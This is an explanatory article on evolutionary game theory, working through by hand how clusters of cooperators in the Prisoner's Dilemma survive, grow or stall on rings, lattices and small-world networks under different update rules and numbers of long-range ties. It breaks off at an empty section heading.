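# Clusters of Cooperators and Weak Ties in Small-World Networks

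## The game, the network and the question

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members copy, or inherit, the behaviour with the highest payoff. Cooperation has been one of its main problems from early on. Individuals who give something up to help others should lose ground to defectors, who take the help and give nothing back, yet cooperation is common among people and many other animals. Part of the explanation may be that individuals deal with only a few neighbours, and cooperators whose neighbours also cooperate can earn enough to hold out against the defectors around them.

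Researchers study this possibility by placing players on a network, where each player interacts only with the neighbours it is tied to. Many use small-world networks, in which most ties are local and a few reach distant parts of the population. In simulations on these networks, clusters of cooperators often last but never spread to the whole population. The question is whether the scarcity of long-range ties stops them from taking over, and the evidence is mixed.

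### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects separately and offer each a large cut in sentence for incriminating the other. If both confess, both get only a small cut. If neither does, the police have little evidence and both get fairly light sentences. Staying silent is cooperation with the other suspect, and confessing is defection. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses the payoffs in the third column below. The other two columns give the versions that most network studies use.

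| Player | Partner | Textbook payoff to player | Temptation version | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 1 | b − c |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 | −c |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | b | b |
| defects | defects | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the textbook payoffs, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, earning 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

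The same arithmetic sinks cooperation in a population where everyone meets everyone. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3x per meeting on average, and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defector's lead is therefore 1 + x, which is positive however many cooperators there are. The standard model of such a population, the replicator equation, makes each strategy grow or shrink in proportion to how far its payoff lies above or below the average. Here it gives

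dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x),

which is negative whenever the population contains both types. Any starting share of defectors, however small, grows until no cooperators are left, and the average payoff falls from near 3 to 1. The result rests on random meeting, and that is the assumption a network removes.

The temptation version of the game has one parameter, b, which usually lies between 1 and 2. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, and all other payoffs are 0. This is a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who meets a defector gets 0 whether they cooperate or defect. In a well-mixed population where a fraction x of players cooperate, cooperators get x on average and defectors get bx. Defectors therefore do better, but their advantage, (b − 1)x, shrinks as cooperators become rare.

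In the donation game, a cooperator bears a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector does neither. In a well-mixed population, a defector's average payoff is always c higher than a cooperator's.

The letter b thus has opposite meanings in the two games. In the temptation version, it is the reward for exploiting a cooperator, so a high b hinders cooperation. In the donation game, it is the benefit a cooperator provides, so a high ratio b/c helps cooperation. Dividing every donation payoff by b − c puts the two games on the same scale. A donation game with b/c = 5 then has a seemingly mild temptation of 1.25, but a cooperator who meets a defector loses 0.25, whereas in the temptation version it would get nothing. No donation game with a positive cost reduces to the temptation version, so a threshold for one does not carry over directly to the other.

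On a network, each player plays with all its neighbours. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, take the sum of the player's payoffs as its income, as does most of the field. With b = 1.5, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 6 and a cooperator with four earns 4, but a defector with only one earns 1.5, so income depends on a player's position as well as its strategy.

### Building a small world

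In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed the standard method for building small-world networks. It starts with a ring of, for example, 1,000 players, each tied to the two nearest players on either side. Each player therefore has four neighbours, and this number is called the player's degree, k. Since each tie joins two players, the ring has 1,000 × 4 / 2 = 2,000 ties. The method then goes through the ties one by one and, with probability p, detaches one end and attaches it to a player picked at random from the whole ring. At p = 0 the ring is unchanged. The method moves about 20 ties at p = 0.01, about 200 at p = 0.1 and all of them at p = 1.

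The average degree stays at four, though some players gain a neighbour and others lose one. *On the properties of small-world network models*, by Barrat and Weigt, gives a formula for the distribution. By this formula, about 69 per cent of players still have exactly four neighbours at p = 0.1, nearly all the others have three or five, and nobody has fewer than two. These networks have no hubs, meaning players with many more neighbours than most, so hubs cannot explain the level of cooperation on them.

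Two measurements describe the effect of rewiring. The path length is the number of ties on the shortest route between two players, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient, C, is the chance that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. On the original ring, a player's four neighbours form six pairs. The two neighbours on the left are tied to each other, as are the two on the right and the nearest one on each side, so C = 3/6 = 0.5.

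Each of those connected pairs forms a triangle with the player. A triangle survives only if rewiring leaves all three of its ties in place, which happens with probability (1 − p)³. Barrat and Weigt therefore estimate C ≈ C(0)(1 − p)³, where C(0) is the value before rewiring. Their simulations, with four neighbours per player and at least 1,000 players, agree closely. Clustering falls from 0.5 to about 0.485 at p = 0.01 and to about 0.36 at p = 0.1, still far above the roughly 0.004 of a fully random network of 1,000 players.

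Path length falls much faster. On the unrewired ring of 1,000 players it is about 125. Newman reports in *Models of the Small World* that about five and a half shortcuts are enough to halve the average path length, and 56 cut it to a tenth. These figures are for a close variant of the model, but the 20 rewired ties at p = 0.01 should likewise leave the ring with a path length between 12 and 63. In simulations he quotes for a denser ring, where each player has ten neighbours, the path length is 50 with no rewiring, 7.4 when p is 1/64, and 3.2 for a random network.

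Barrat and Weigt found that the share of ties one must rewire to halve the average distance between people falls as one over the population size, so a large population needs no more rewired ties than a small one. But clustering depends on the share of ties rewired, p, and hardly at all on population size. A few rewired ties can therefore create a small world by bringing everyone close together while leaving nearly every neighbourhood as it was.

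Newman describes a variant that adds random ties without removing any. This keeps the network connected, which rewiring does not guarantee, and preserves slightly more clustering. At p = 0.1, a formula in *The structure and function of complex networks* gives 0.39, compared with 0.36 for rewiring. Adding ties also gives some players extra neighbours, which can raise their total payoff in games where players add up their payoffs. A study that adds ties can therefore change payoffs as well as network structure. Szabó and Fáth describe a third construction that avoids this problem by rewiring a square grid so that every player keeps exactly four neighbours. But a square grid with four neighbours has no triangles, so C is zero throughout, and any effect of rewiring there must come from something other than lost clustering.

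### Two meanings of "weak tie"

The term "weak tie" comes from sociology. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, their intimacy and the services they do for each other. Close friends have a strong tie and acquaintances a weak one. This definition describes only the relationship between two people, not the network around them.

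Granovetter argued that bridges, ties that are the only route between two people, are weak ties, except in the unlikely case where neither person has any other strong tie. If A has strong ties to both B and C, then B and C will probably meet, because both spend a lot of time with A, and they will probably get on, because friends tend to be alike. It should therefore be rare for B and C not to know each other. When they do, A can also reach B through C, so the tie between A and B is not a bridge.

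Granovetter concluded that bridges are weak ties, but he noted that weak ties are "certainly not automatically bridges", since two acquaintances who work in the same office may share dozens of friends. He also described a looser kind, the local bridge, whose two ends would be more than two steps apart if the tie were removed. On the ring with four neighbours, no tie qualifies because the two ends of every tie have a neighbour in common. A tie moved to join opposite sides of the ring of 1,000 would be a local bridge, as its ends would otherwise be 250 steps apart.

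Only that second, structural property matters in small-world models. In this section, a weak tie is one that joins two otherwise separate neighbourhoods, whatever passes along it. Szabó and Fáth give every tie in the games they review a weight of one, and most models do the same. A rewired tie then gives a player as much income and the same opportunity to copy as a local tie, and is weak only because it connects separate neighbourhoods.

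The two meanings of "weak tie" often go together in real networks. Mrowinski, Orzechowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay between tie strength and neighbourhood topology in complex networks*, found that stronger ties tend to join people with more neighbours in common, both in social networks and in some networks of other kinds. Scientific collaboration had seemed to be an exception, and it fits the pattern only with measures that allow a tie to have a different weight for each of the two people it joins. Because this is only a correlation, close friends may still have few neighbours in common, and distant acquaintances may have many. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, criticize the literature for still using the term in both senses at once, and they restrict their own analysis to the structural one. A result about rewired ties in a model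 doesn't show what happens when people merely interact less often or for lower stakes.

### Who copies whom

A model also needs an update rule, which sets how a player decides whom to copy. Most studies use one of four rules. These can give quite different results, as in this example. Suppose a defector has four neighbours in the temptation version with b = 1.5. One neighbour is a cooperator who earns 3. The other three are defectors who earn 1.5 each, as does the player itself.

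Under the *imitate the best* rule, the player looks at all its neighbours and copies the one with the highest income, if that is more than its own. The rule is deterministic, and since the cooperator earns 3, the defector is certain to switch.

Under the replicator rule, the player picks one neighbour at random and can copy it only if that neighbour earns more. The probability of copying is the difference in their incomes divided by the largest possible difference, which here is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The player picks the cooperator one time in four and then copies it with probability 1.5/6, so it switches with probability 1/16. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, this rule reproduces the replicator equation.

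*The Fermi rule.* The player again picks a neighbour at random and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)), where Δ is the neighbour's income minus the player's own and K is the amount of noise. With K = 1, a player that picks the cooperator copies it 82 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of copying it is about 20 per cent. A player that picks a neighbour earning 1.5 less than itself still copies it 18 per cent of the time. When K is very small, the player nearly always copies a neighbour that earns more and almost never copies one that earns less. When K is very large, it copies the neighbour about half the time, whatever their incomes.

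Under the *death-birth* rule, a player picked at random dies, or gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place with chances proportional to their payoffs. The four neighbours here earn 7.5 in total, of which 3 goes to cooperators, so a cooperator takes the place with probability 3/7.5, or 40 per cent. Roca and colleagues use the name for a rule that also counts the player's own payoff, which lowers this probability to a third. The exact theory of cooperation on networks normally leaves it out.

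So the same defector in the same spot becomes a cooperator with a probability of 1, 1/16, about 1/5 or 2/5, depending on the update rule. In simulations by Roca and colleagues on a square grid with eight neighbours per player, the grid stops favouring cooperators near b = 1.7 under imitate the best, but near b = 1.15 under the replicator rule. Earlier studies had attributed a well-known disagreement between their results to the games, but Roca and colleagues traced it to this difference in rules. Timing also varies, with all players updating at once in some models and one at a time in others, and Szabó and Fáth warn that the resulting patterns can differ fundamentally.

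Much of the exact mathematics assumes weak selection, a limit in which payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. The term is unrelated to weak ties. Under death-birth updating, each neighbour has nearly the same chance of filling the vacant place in this limit, and the defector above would become a cooperator with a probability just over 1/4.

### Lasting and taking over

Cooperators survive if some remain at the time of observation. Coexistence is a stronger condition, in which a mixture of cooperators and defectors lasts a long time. Fixation is the state in which the whole population has one strategy, either cooperation or defection.

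Copying makes fixation permanent, since no player can copy a strategy that nobody uses. Szabó and Fáth point out that if the copying rule involves chance, a finite population will eventually reach one of the two uniform states, but the waiting time grows very rapidly with population size. Coexistence in a simulation therefore usually means that neither strategy died out before the run ended. Roca and colleagues, for instance, follow 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds and average the share of cooperators over the last 1,000. Imitate the best is a special case, because a rule without chance can lock a population permanently into a mixed pattern that either stays the same or repeats every few rounds.

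An average can also hide the difference between the two outcomes. If 100 runs end with cooperators at 50 per cent on average, every run may have settled into an even mixture, or half the runs may have ended in full cooperation and half in full defection. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the separate runs. Theorists avoid the problem by computing the probability that cooperation eventually takes over when it starts with one cooperator among N players. If payoffs made no difference, this probability would be 1/N, or one in a thousand on the ring above. A network favours fixation of cooperation when the probability is higher than 1/N.

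Cooperators who would vanish in a mixed population can survive on a grid by forming clusters, as Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992. In many later simulations on small-world networks, they also survive without reaching fixation. Granovetter's argument suggests that cooperation should spread further. He held that "whatever is to be diffused" gets further through weak ties than through strong ones, because strong ties keep leading back to the same people. If cooperation spread like a rumour, a few shortcuts would carry it around the ring in a handful of steps.

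People can pick up a rumour from a single contact, though. Tschofenig and Guilbeault deal with behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have, so a single tie cannot spread it. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma compares incomes rather than waiting for a fixed number of contacts, and the income of a cooperator at the far end of a long tie depends on who its other neighbours are. Long ties can also help defectors, since a defector tied to a distant cluster collects b from a cooperator it would otherwise never have met.

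The clusters may stop growing because too few weak ties lead out of each one, in which case adding weak ties should help cooperation take over. Or weak ties may mainly expose clusters to defectors, so that adding more should shrink the clusters, and a population would do better with fewer weak ties.

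## How a cluster of cooperators survives and grows

Whether a cluster survives and grows depends on its edge, where cooperators and defectors can copy one another. On an unrewired ring, which has no long ties, we can work out by hand what happens there. Suppose each player has four neighbours, the two nearest on either side, and plays the temptation version of the game, with payoffs of 1, 0, b and 0. Everyone imitates the best and updates at once.

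### The border on a ring

A long block of cooperators sits next to a long block of defectors. Counting away from the border, the cooperators are C1, C2, C3 and so on, and the defectors are D1, D2, D3 and so on. C1's neighbours are C2, C3, D1 and D2, so C1 earns 2. D1's neighbours are C1, C2, D2 and D3, so D1 earns 2b. The last two columns of the table give the highest income among each player's cooperating neighbours and the highest among its defecting neighbours.

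| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Income | Best-paid cooperating neighbour | Best-paid defecting neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| C2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2b |
| C1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2b |
| D1 | 2 | 2b | 3 | b |
| D2 | 1 | b | 2 | 2b |
| D3 | 0 | 0 | none | 2b |

D1 copies C2 if C2's payoff of 3 is more than D1's own 2b, which means b must be below 1.5. No other defector switches. D2 has C1 as a neighbour, but C1 earns only 2, less than the 2b earned by D1, which is also D2's neighbour. C1 and C2 both have D1 as a neighbour, but each also has a cooperating neighbour that earns 4, so they keep cooperating unless b is above 2.

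If b is below 1.5, D1 becomes a cooperator and the same incomes appear one place further along, so the border moves one place every round. If b is between 1.5 and 2, nobody changes. If b is above 2, C1 and C2 both copy D1, and the cooperators lose two places a round. Most studies keep b between 1 and 2, and in that range a long block never shrinks.

Both thresholds come from counting cooperating neighbours. C2 has three and earns 3, while D1 has two and earns 2b, so C2 earns more than D1 only if b is below 3/2. C3 has four and earns 4, so D1 earns more than C3 only if b is above 2.

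In the donation game, a cooperator incurs the cost c for each of its four neighbours whatever they do, so C2 earns 3b − 4c and C3 earns 4b − 4c, while D1 still earns 2b, where b is now the benefit. The cooperators advance if 3b − 4c exceeds 2b, which requires a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c above 4. They hold their position at ratios between 2 and 4 and retreat below 2. A ratio of 3.5 corresponds to a temptation of 1.4, at which the cooperators would advance in the temptation version. In the donation game they do not, because C2 loses c against D1 instead of getting nothing.

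### The smallest blocks that last

The cooperators in a short block may all have too few cooperating neighbours to match the payoffs of the defectors outside. The next table covers a single block surrounded by defectors in the temptation version.

| Cooperators in a row | Their incomes | Best-paid defector beside them | b below 1.5 | b between 1.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | b | disappears | disappears |
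| 2 | 1, 1 | 2b | disappears | disappears |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2b | disappears | disappears |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2b | grows to 6 | disappears |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 2b | grows to 7 | stays at 5 |

The smallest block that grows has four cooperators, but when b is between 1.5 and 2, the smallest that survives has five. Blocks that disappear do so in a single round. The block of five survives because of its middle player, the only one with four cooperating neighbours. The other four are all tied to that player, so none of them copies the defectors outside.

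Longer blocks also have a smaller share of their ties to defectors. A block of n cooperators, where n is at least two, has 2n − 3 ties among its own members and always six to defectors. A block of four has five ties inside and six outside, while a block of 50 has 97 inside and six outside.

A growing block does not take over the whole ring. If a ring of 1,000 starts with one block of four cooperators and 996 defectors, and b = 1.2, the block gains two players a round until two defectors are left after 497 rounds. These two do not switch, because each has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.6, while the best-paid cooperator either can see earns 3. The cooperators near them do not switch either, because each can see a cooperator earning 4. The ring therefore stays at 998 cooperators and two defectors.

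When b is above 4/3, the last two defectors each earn more than 4, so the four nearest cooperators copy them. The gap between the cluster's two ends widens to six defectors, shrinks to four and then two, and this cycle repeats forever. If the gap has an odd number of defectors, it shrinks to one. That defector earns 4b, more than any cooperator can, so all four of its neighbours copy it. The gap then shrinks from five defectors to three and then one, and the cycle repeats.

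So under this rule, the last gap between two advancing borders never closes, even where cooperators win every long border. Every pair of blocks that grow towards each other leaves such a gap. Cooperation can therefore last without reaching fixation for a reason unrelated to a lack of weak ties.

### Why triangles matter

D1 would never copy C1, because both have two cooperating neighbours and D1 gets b from each while C1 gets 1. The block grows only because D1 is also tied to C2, the cooperator beyond C1, which has more cooperating neighbours. C1, C2 and D1 therefore form a triangle.

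If each player has only its nearest neighbour on each side, those triangles disappear. C1 now earns 1, C2 earns 2 and D1 earns b. The block cannot grow at any b above 1, because D1's only cooperating neighbour, C1, earns less than D1 does. If everyone imitates the best, the block also does not shrink while b is below 2, because C1's neighbour C2 earns more than D1. If players instead compare themselves with a random neighbour, C1 will sometimes pick D1 and copy it. Szabó and Fáth conclude that cooperators on such a chain die out under any rule of this kind that favours the strategy with the higher payoff.

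Triangles help a second time, after D1 has switched. The new cooperator already has C1 and C2 as neighbours, so it immediately earns 2. C1's income rises to 3, which D2 must see for the border to move again. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) describes the same process on grids. A converted player has ties to the neighbours of the cooperator it copied. Those neighbours probably cooperate too, so the player starts in a well-protected position.

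Their simulations compared grids with random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours as on the grid. With four neighbours per player, where the square grid has no triangles, the results were very similar. With six or eight neighbours, the grids have clustering coefficients of 0.40 and 0.43, and cooperation did much better on them than on the random networks under the imitate-the-best rule.

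Clusters of cooperators can grow without triangles on some networks. On a square grid with four neighbours, which has no triangles, a cooperator on a straight border has one cooperator behind it and one on each side, so it earns 3. The defector opposite earns only b, so it can copy the border cooperator directly. In *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006), clusters on this grid expand horizontally and vertically when b is between 3/2 and 2, leaving behind a rectangular "railway" network of defectors. To grow, a cluster needs a high-earning cooperator among the neighbours of its border defectors. Triangles provide one on the ring, where the border is a single point and C1 has no neighbours along it.

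### The lattice of 1992

Nowak and May's 1992 model used the same payoffs and the same rule on a square lattice. Each player played against its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares and once against itself. The game against itself gives each cooperator 1 and each defector 0, which helps cooperators a little. Many later versions leave it out.

Without the game against oneself, the counting works as on the ring. A cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, a cooperator one row further in earns 8, and a defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators advance if b is below 5/3, the border stays still if b is between 5/3 and 8/3, and defectors advance if b is above 8/3. With the game against oneself, the cooperators earn 6 and 9, and the thresholds rise to 2 and 3.

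A cluster again needs a minimum size to survive. Nowak works out the small cases for the version without the extra game. A lone cooperator always disappears. In a square of four, each cooperator earns 3 and the defectors along the sides earn 2b, so the square grows if b is below 3/2 and vanishes if b is above it. A square of nine also grows in all directions when b is below 3/2. When b is between 3/2 and 5/3, it grows along the sides but not at the corners, reaching 21 players after one round. When b is between 5/3 and 8/3, it stays the same size.

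The lattice, unlike the ring, has corners. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. Nearby cooperators can see others who earn 8, so they copy the corner defector only if b is above 8/5. When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight boundaries while defectors advance at corners, and clusters of cooperators grow, collide, break up and form again. In Nowak's simulations on a lattice of 100 by 100, the share of cooperators in this range settles at about 30 per cent from nearly any starting point, although the pattern keeps changing.

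When b is below 8/5, cooperators hold most of the lattice, with thin lines of defectors between them. These lines remain where two fronts of cooperators meet, and they correspond to the last gap on the ring. Single defectors also survive, and at low b they behave much as they do on the ring. A lone defector grows into a square of nine, which then shrinks back to one. When b is above 5/3, most players defect and only a few motionless clusters of cooperators remain.

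### One player at a time

A year after Nowak and May's paper, Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that the patterns depended on everyone updating at once. In real populations, they argued, people and animals act at different times on information that may be out of date. They repeated one of the simulations, starting with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators. When everyone updated together, they got the same symmetrical pattern of cooperators and defectors as Nowak and May. When at most one player updated at a time, still copying the highest-scoring player in its neighbourhood, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They also found that when players updated one at a time using out-of-date scores, longer delays led to more cooperation.

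The order of updating can affect whether a straight border stays straight. On the lattice without the game against oneself, at b = 1.65, border defectors earn 4.95 and border cooperators earn 5. If all update at once, a whole row of defectors switches together and the new border is also straight. If a single defector switches alone, the defector next to it now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 6.6. The new cooperator earns 3, and its highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 6, so when it next updates, it copies the defector and switches back.

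Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994, arguing that spatial structure benefits cooperators under a wider set of conditions. In an example from Nowak's later account, a block of nine cooperators at b = 1.59 still spreads through a population of defectors when players update one at a time, though its outline is ragged. He accepts that irregular borders favour defectors.

In the most thorough test, Roca and colleagues ran four update rules with both synchronous and asynchronous updating, on lattices with eight neighbours and for a large range of games. With the replicator rule, the order of updating barely affected the outcome. With imitate the best, it mattered only in one small region, where the temptation is above about 5/3 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector is close to zero. Huberman and Glance's result is correct for the game they chose, which lies in that region,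 but it doesn't carry over to most other games.

Updating one player at a time doesn't change the outcome on the ring either. At a straight border, D1 is the only player with a reason to change when b is below 1.5, so the border stays straight and advances by one place per generation on average. When b is between 1.5 and 2, nobody has a reason to change, and the border stays where it is.

### From a scattered start

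The calculations so far start with a block of cooperators already in place, but most simulations scatter cooperators and defectors at random, usually half of each. The highest scores then go to defectors whose neighbours all cooperate. On the ring, one player in 16 starts with four cooperating neighbours. A defector in that position scores 4b, more than any cooperator can, and all four neighbours copy it.

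At the start, a ring of 1,000 should contain about 31 runs of four or more cooperators, and about 16 of five or more, which are long enough to grow in isolation. But the defector at the end of a run may also have cooperators on its far side, and then it earns 3b or 4b instead of 2b. A run of exactly four gets through the first round intact only if, at both ends, the two players beyond that defector also defect, which has a one in 16 chance. Most of the starting cooperators are therefore lost within a few rounds.

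The defectors' advantage is short-lived because they need cooperators to exploit. Once their neighbours have copied them, defectors earn little, and the surviving clusters of cooperators can start to expand. In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior in Evolutionary Prisoner's*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) simulated 10,000 players, mostly on a square grid with four neighbours each. All players updated at the same time by copying the most successful player nearby. The share of cooperators first dropped steeply, in what the paper calls the enduring period, and then, if any clusters were left, climbed again in the expanding period.

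Shigaki and colleagues measured the number, size and shape of the clusters through both stages. The shape measure compares the ties inside a cluster with its ties to defectors on a scale from −1 to 1, and compact clusters score above zero. During the expanding period, the clusters became fewer, larger and more compact as growing clusters merged with their neighbours. The number of clusters that survived the first stage depended on the starting share of cooperators. When many survived, they hindered each other's growth and left defectors between them.

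A single measurement of cooperation early in a run can be misleading. If only a few cooperators remain after five rounds, they may soon die out or spread through the population, and only the size of the surviving clusters distinguishes these cases.

### When copying involves chance

Everything above assumes that players always find their best-paid neighbour. Under a different rule, one player at a time picks one random neighbour and copies that neighbour only if it earns more. The Fermi rule reduces to this when there is very little noise.

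At the straight border on the ring, with b below 1.5, D1 still switches to cooperation if it picks C2, which happens one time in four. But C1 now defects if it picks D1, which also happens one time in four, so the border moves forward and back equally often. Under imitate-the-best, C1 kept cooperating because its comparison always included C3.

D2 can also change strategy. It earns b, and if it happens to pick C1, which earns 2, it becomes a cooperator, separated from the block by D1. D1 then has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. No cooperator near D1 earns that much, so D1 keeps defecting, while C1 and C2, which earn 3 each, can now both copy it. D2 itself earns only 1 and will probably go back to defecting. On average, the block loses ground through this change, which is enough to make the border drift back at every b above 1.

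*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on Newman-Watts networks* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2008) found the same in simulations of 100,000 to a million players on this ring, using the Fermi rule and updating one player at a time. As the noise K approached zero, the limit for cooperation fell to b = 1, whereas under imitate the best, blocks stop growing at b = 1.5.

A moderate amount of noise (K) helped cooperators. At b = 1.03, they died out if K was below about 0.079. As K rose above that, they first coexisted with defectors, then took over the entire ring, and finally died out again. Above a K of roughly 0.15, coexistence no longer occurred at any b, and the ring became either entirely cooperative or entirely defecting, depending on b. The three outcomes meet at b of about 1.05, so these effects occur very close to b = 1, where defecting against a cooperator gives no higher payoff than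 cooperating.

On the ring, noise eliminates most of the range of b in which cooperators could survive, because a border that moves at random soon becomes irregular. But noise also removes the last defectors, who would remain forever under the imitate-the-best rule, because a defector who earns slightly more than its neighbours will sometimes copy one of them anyway. Cooperation can then reach fixation without any long-range ties if the temptation is small enough.

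Vukov and colleagues chose this ring because they expected its triangles and its one-dimensional layout to have opposite effects on cooperation. On many other networks, triangles keep cooperation alive at low noise. Szabó and Fáth describe how this happens on networks where each player belongs to two triangles that meet only at that player. Three cooperators in a triangle earn 2 each, and the defectors next to them earn b, so one of these defectors will probably switch to cooperating. The new cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while the remaining defector in its triangle now earns 2b, so the new cooperator may well switch back. But the cooperator at the shared corner now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, so if b is below 3/2, the remaining defector may copy it first. That completes a second triangle of cooperators, which can hold out against the defectors around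 it, and the process repeats at its corners.

Triangles help cooperators survive only if they connect across the network. Szabó and Fáth report simulations of several networks, all with four neighbours per player. Cooperation survived as the noise went to zero on the kagome lattice, a flat pattern of triangles that meet at their corners. It did not survive on a lattice of four-player groups, where each player had ties to the three others in its group and one tie to another group. This lattice did worse despite its higher clustering coefficient, 1/2 compared with 1/3 for the kagome lattice. Its triangles all lie inside the groups, and the single ties between groups are not part of any triangle. In their later review, Roca and colleagues accept such networks as an exception to their claim that clustering helps cooperation.

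The ring's triangles are connected all the way round, but cooperation still fails there at low noise. Vukov and colleagues attribute this to the ring being one-dimensional, so two advancing fronts can't go around each other. When they added long-range ties, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a wider range of b.

Roca and colleagues (2008) explain more generally why the benefit is large under imitate the best and small under most other rules. A player's income depends on the share of cooperators among its own neighbours rather than in the whole population. A cluster raises that share for its members but also for the defectors next to it, and a defector always earns more than a cooperator with the same share of cooperating neighbours. Extra cooperating neighbours alone therefore do little for cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

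Cooperators need a rule that makes players compare themselves with the highest-earning cooperator among their neighbours. The imitate-the-best rule does this and involves no chance, so a cluster's edge advances evenly and stays straight, and cooperators do best along straight edges. When a rule involves chance, edges become ragged, and the outcome depends more on ordinary neighbours than on the highest-earning one. Clustering helps even less under weak selection, because higher payoffs then hardly help a cluster recruit.

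Roca and colleagues simulated the whole range of Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that grids helped cooperation substantially only under imitate the best. This contradicted *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002), which had concluded that space promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma for "a small but important parameter range". Roca and colleagues object that Hauert ran his populations for only 48 rounds, when they need more than a thousand to settle.

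The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give a benefit that holds only over a small range. Under the replicator rule, the eight-neighbour grid modestly benefits cooperators up to about b = 1.15 in games where a cooperator loses nothing to a defector. The benefit nearly vanishes when averaged over games where the cooperator does lose something.

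## What a weak tie does at the edge of a cluster

A weak tie lets a player see and copy someone it would otherwise never meet, but it doesn't connect the player to the neighbours who make that person's strategy successful. A ring where each player has four neighbours is simple enough to show the effect. The players play the temptation version of the game, and all of them imitate the best and update at the same time. Adding long ties one at a time, while keeping all the local ties, gives the players at the two ends of each long tie five neighbours.

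### A cooperator tied to a distant defector

Suppose a tie joins X, a cooperator deep inside a long cluster, to Y, a defector in the middle of a long stretch of defectors. X earns 4 from its local neighbours and nothing from Y. Y earns b from X, and Y's local neighbours earn 0. Since 4 is more than b, Y copies X.

Y now earns 1, all of it from X, because its four local neighbours still defect. Each of those neighbours earns b from Y, which is more than 1, so none of them copies Y. Players further out see only defectors. Y keeps cooperating because X now earns 5 and is still its highest-earning neighbour. For any b between 1 and 2, the tie produces one new cooperator and nothing changes after that. A rumour that reached Y, by contrast, would have spread to Y's neighbours in the next round.

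Vilone, Sánchez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2010), in *Random topologies and the emergence of cooperation*, describe the same conversion on a ring where each player has two neighbours. Without long ties, no defector on that ring ever switches, but a long tie to a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours converts one player. That player then earns 1 while its neighbours earn b, so the conversion spreads no further here too.

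### How many ties start a new cluster

If three long ties connect three cooperators deep inside clusters to three defectors who stand side by side, all three defectors switch. Each then has two cooperating neighbours beside it and one far away, so it earns 3. On each side, the defector next to the row earns 2b, which is less than 3 if b is below 1.5, so it copies the cooperators. The next defector out is also tied to the end of the row, and it copies them too. The row grows from three cooperators to seven in one round, then by two a round. Without the long ties, it would vanish at once.

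Two ties that end side by side are not enough. Each converted player earns 2, the defectors on either side each earn 2b by exploiting both converted players, and nobody else switches. But two ties can be enough if their endpoints are arranged differently, as the table shows.

| Where the long ties end | Income of the new cooperators | Best-paid defector beside them | b below 1.5 | b between 1.5 and 2 |
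|---|---|---|---|---|
| one tie on one player | 1 | b | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |
| two ties on neighbours side by side | 2, 2 | 2b | stays at 2 | stays at 2 |
| two ties on players two places apart | 2, 2 | 2b | grows | alternates between 2 and 4 |
| two ties on the same player | 2 | b | grows | grows to 5 and stops |
| three ties on a row of three | 3, 3, 3 | 2b | grows | stays at 3 |

Cooperation spreads best from a player with two long ties. That player earns 2 when it switches to cooperation, while its four neighbours earn only b, so all four copy it at any b below 2. The result is a block of five, the smallest that lasts on its own when b is between 1.5 and 2. If the two ties instead end at players two places apart, the defector between the two new cooperators earns 2b. The first defector beyond each cooperator sees that income and so keeps defecting. The second does not see it and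 copies the cooperator. If b is below 1.5, the gaps fill in the following round.

The side-by-side pair fails because the same defectors profit from both cooperators. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) reports this obstacle throughout simulations of 10,000 players, each with eight neighbours and all imitating the best. A cooperator with only a few defecting neighbours left cannot convert any that also have a stray cooperator beside them, because those defectors earn the temptation payoff b twice. At high b, almost all the clusters that survived on random networks consisted of one cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperated, or of two such players joined together. On the square lattice the survivors were full rectangles of at least three by three, which also contain at least one cooperator with no defecting neighbour.

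A few random ties rarely end close enough together to help each other in this way. Adding 20 long ties to a ring of 1,000 players, which increases the number of ties by 1 per cent, produces on average only 0.8 players with two or more long ties and about 0.06 rows of three players who each have a long tie. With 200 long ties, the averages are about 62 and 36. Most of these players will still be in the wrong place, because the near ends of their ties must lie among defectors and the far ends in clusters of cooperators. But ten times as many ties give about 80 times as many players with two or more, so the help that long ties give each other grows much faster than their number.

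### A border defector tied to another cluster

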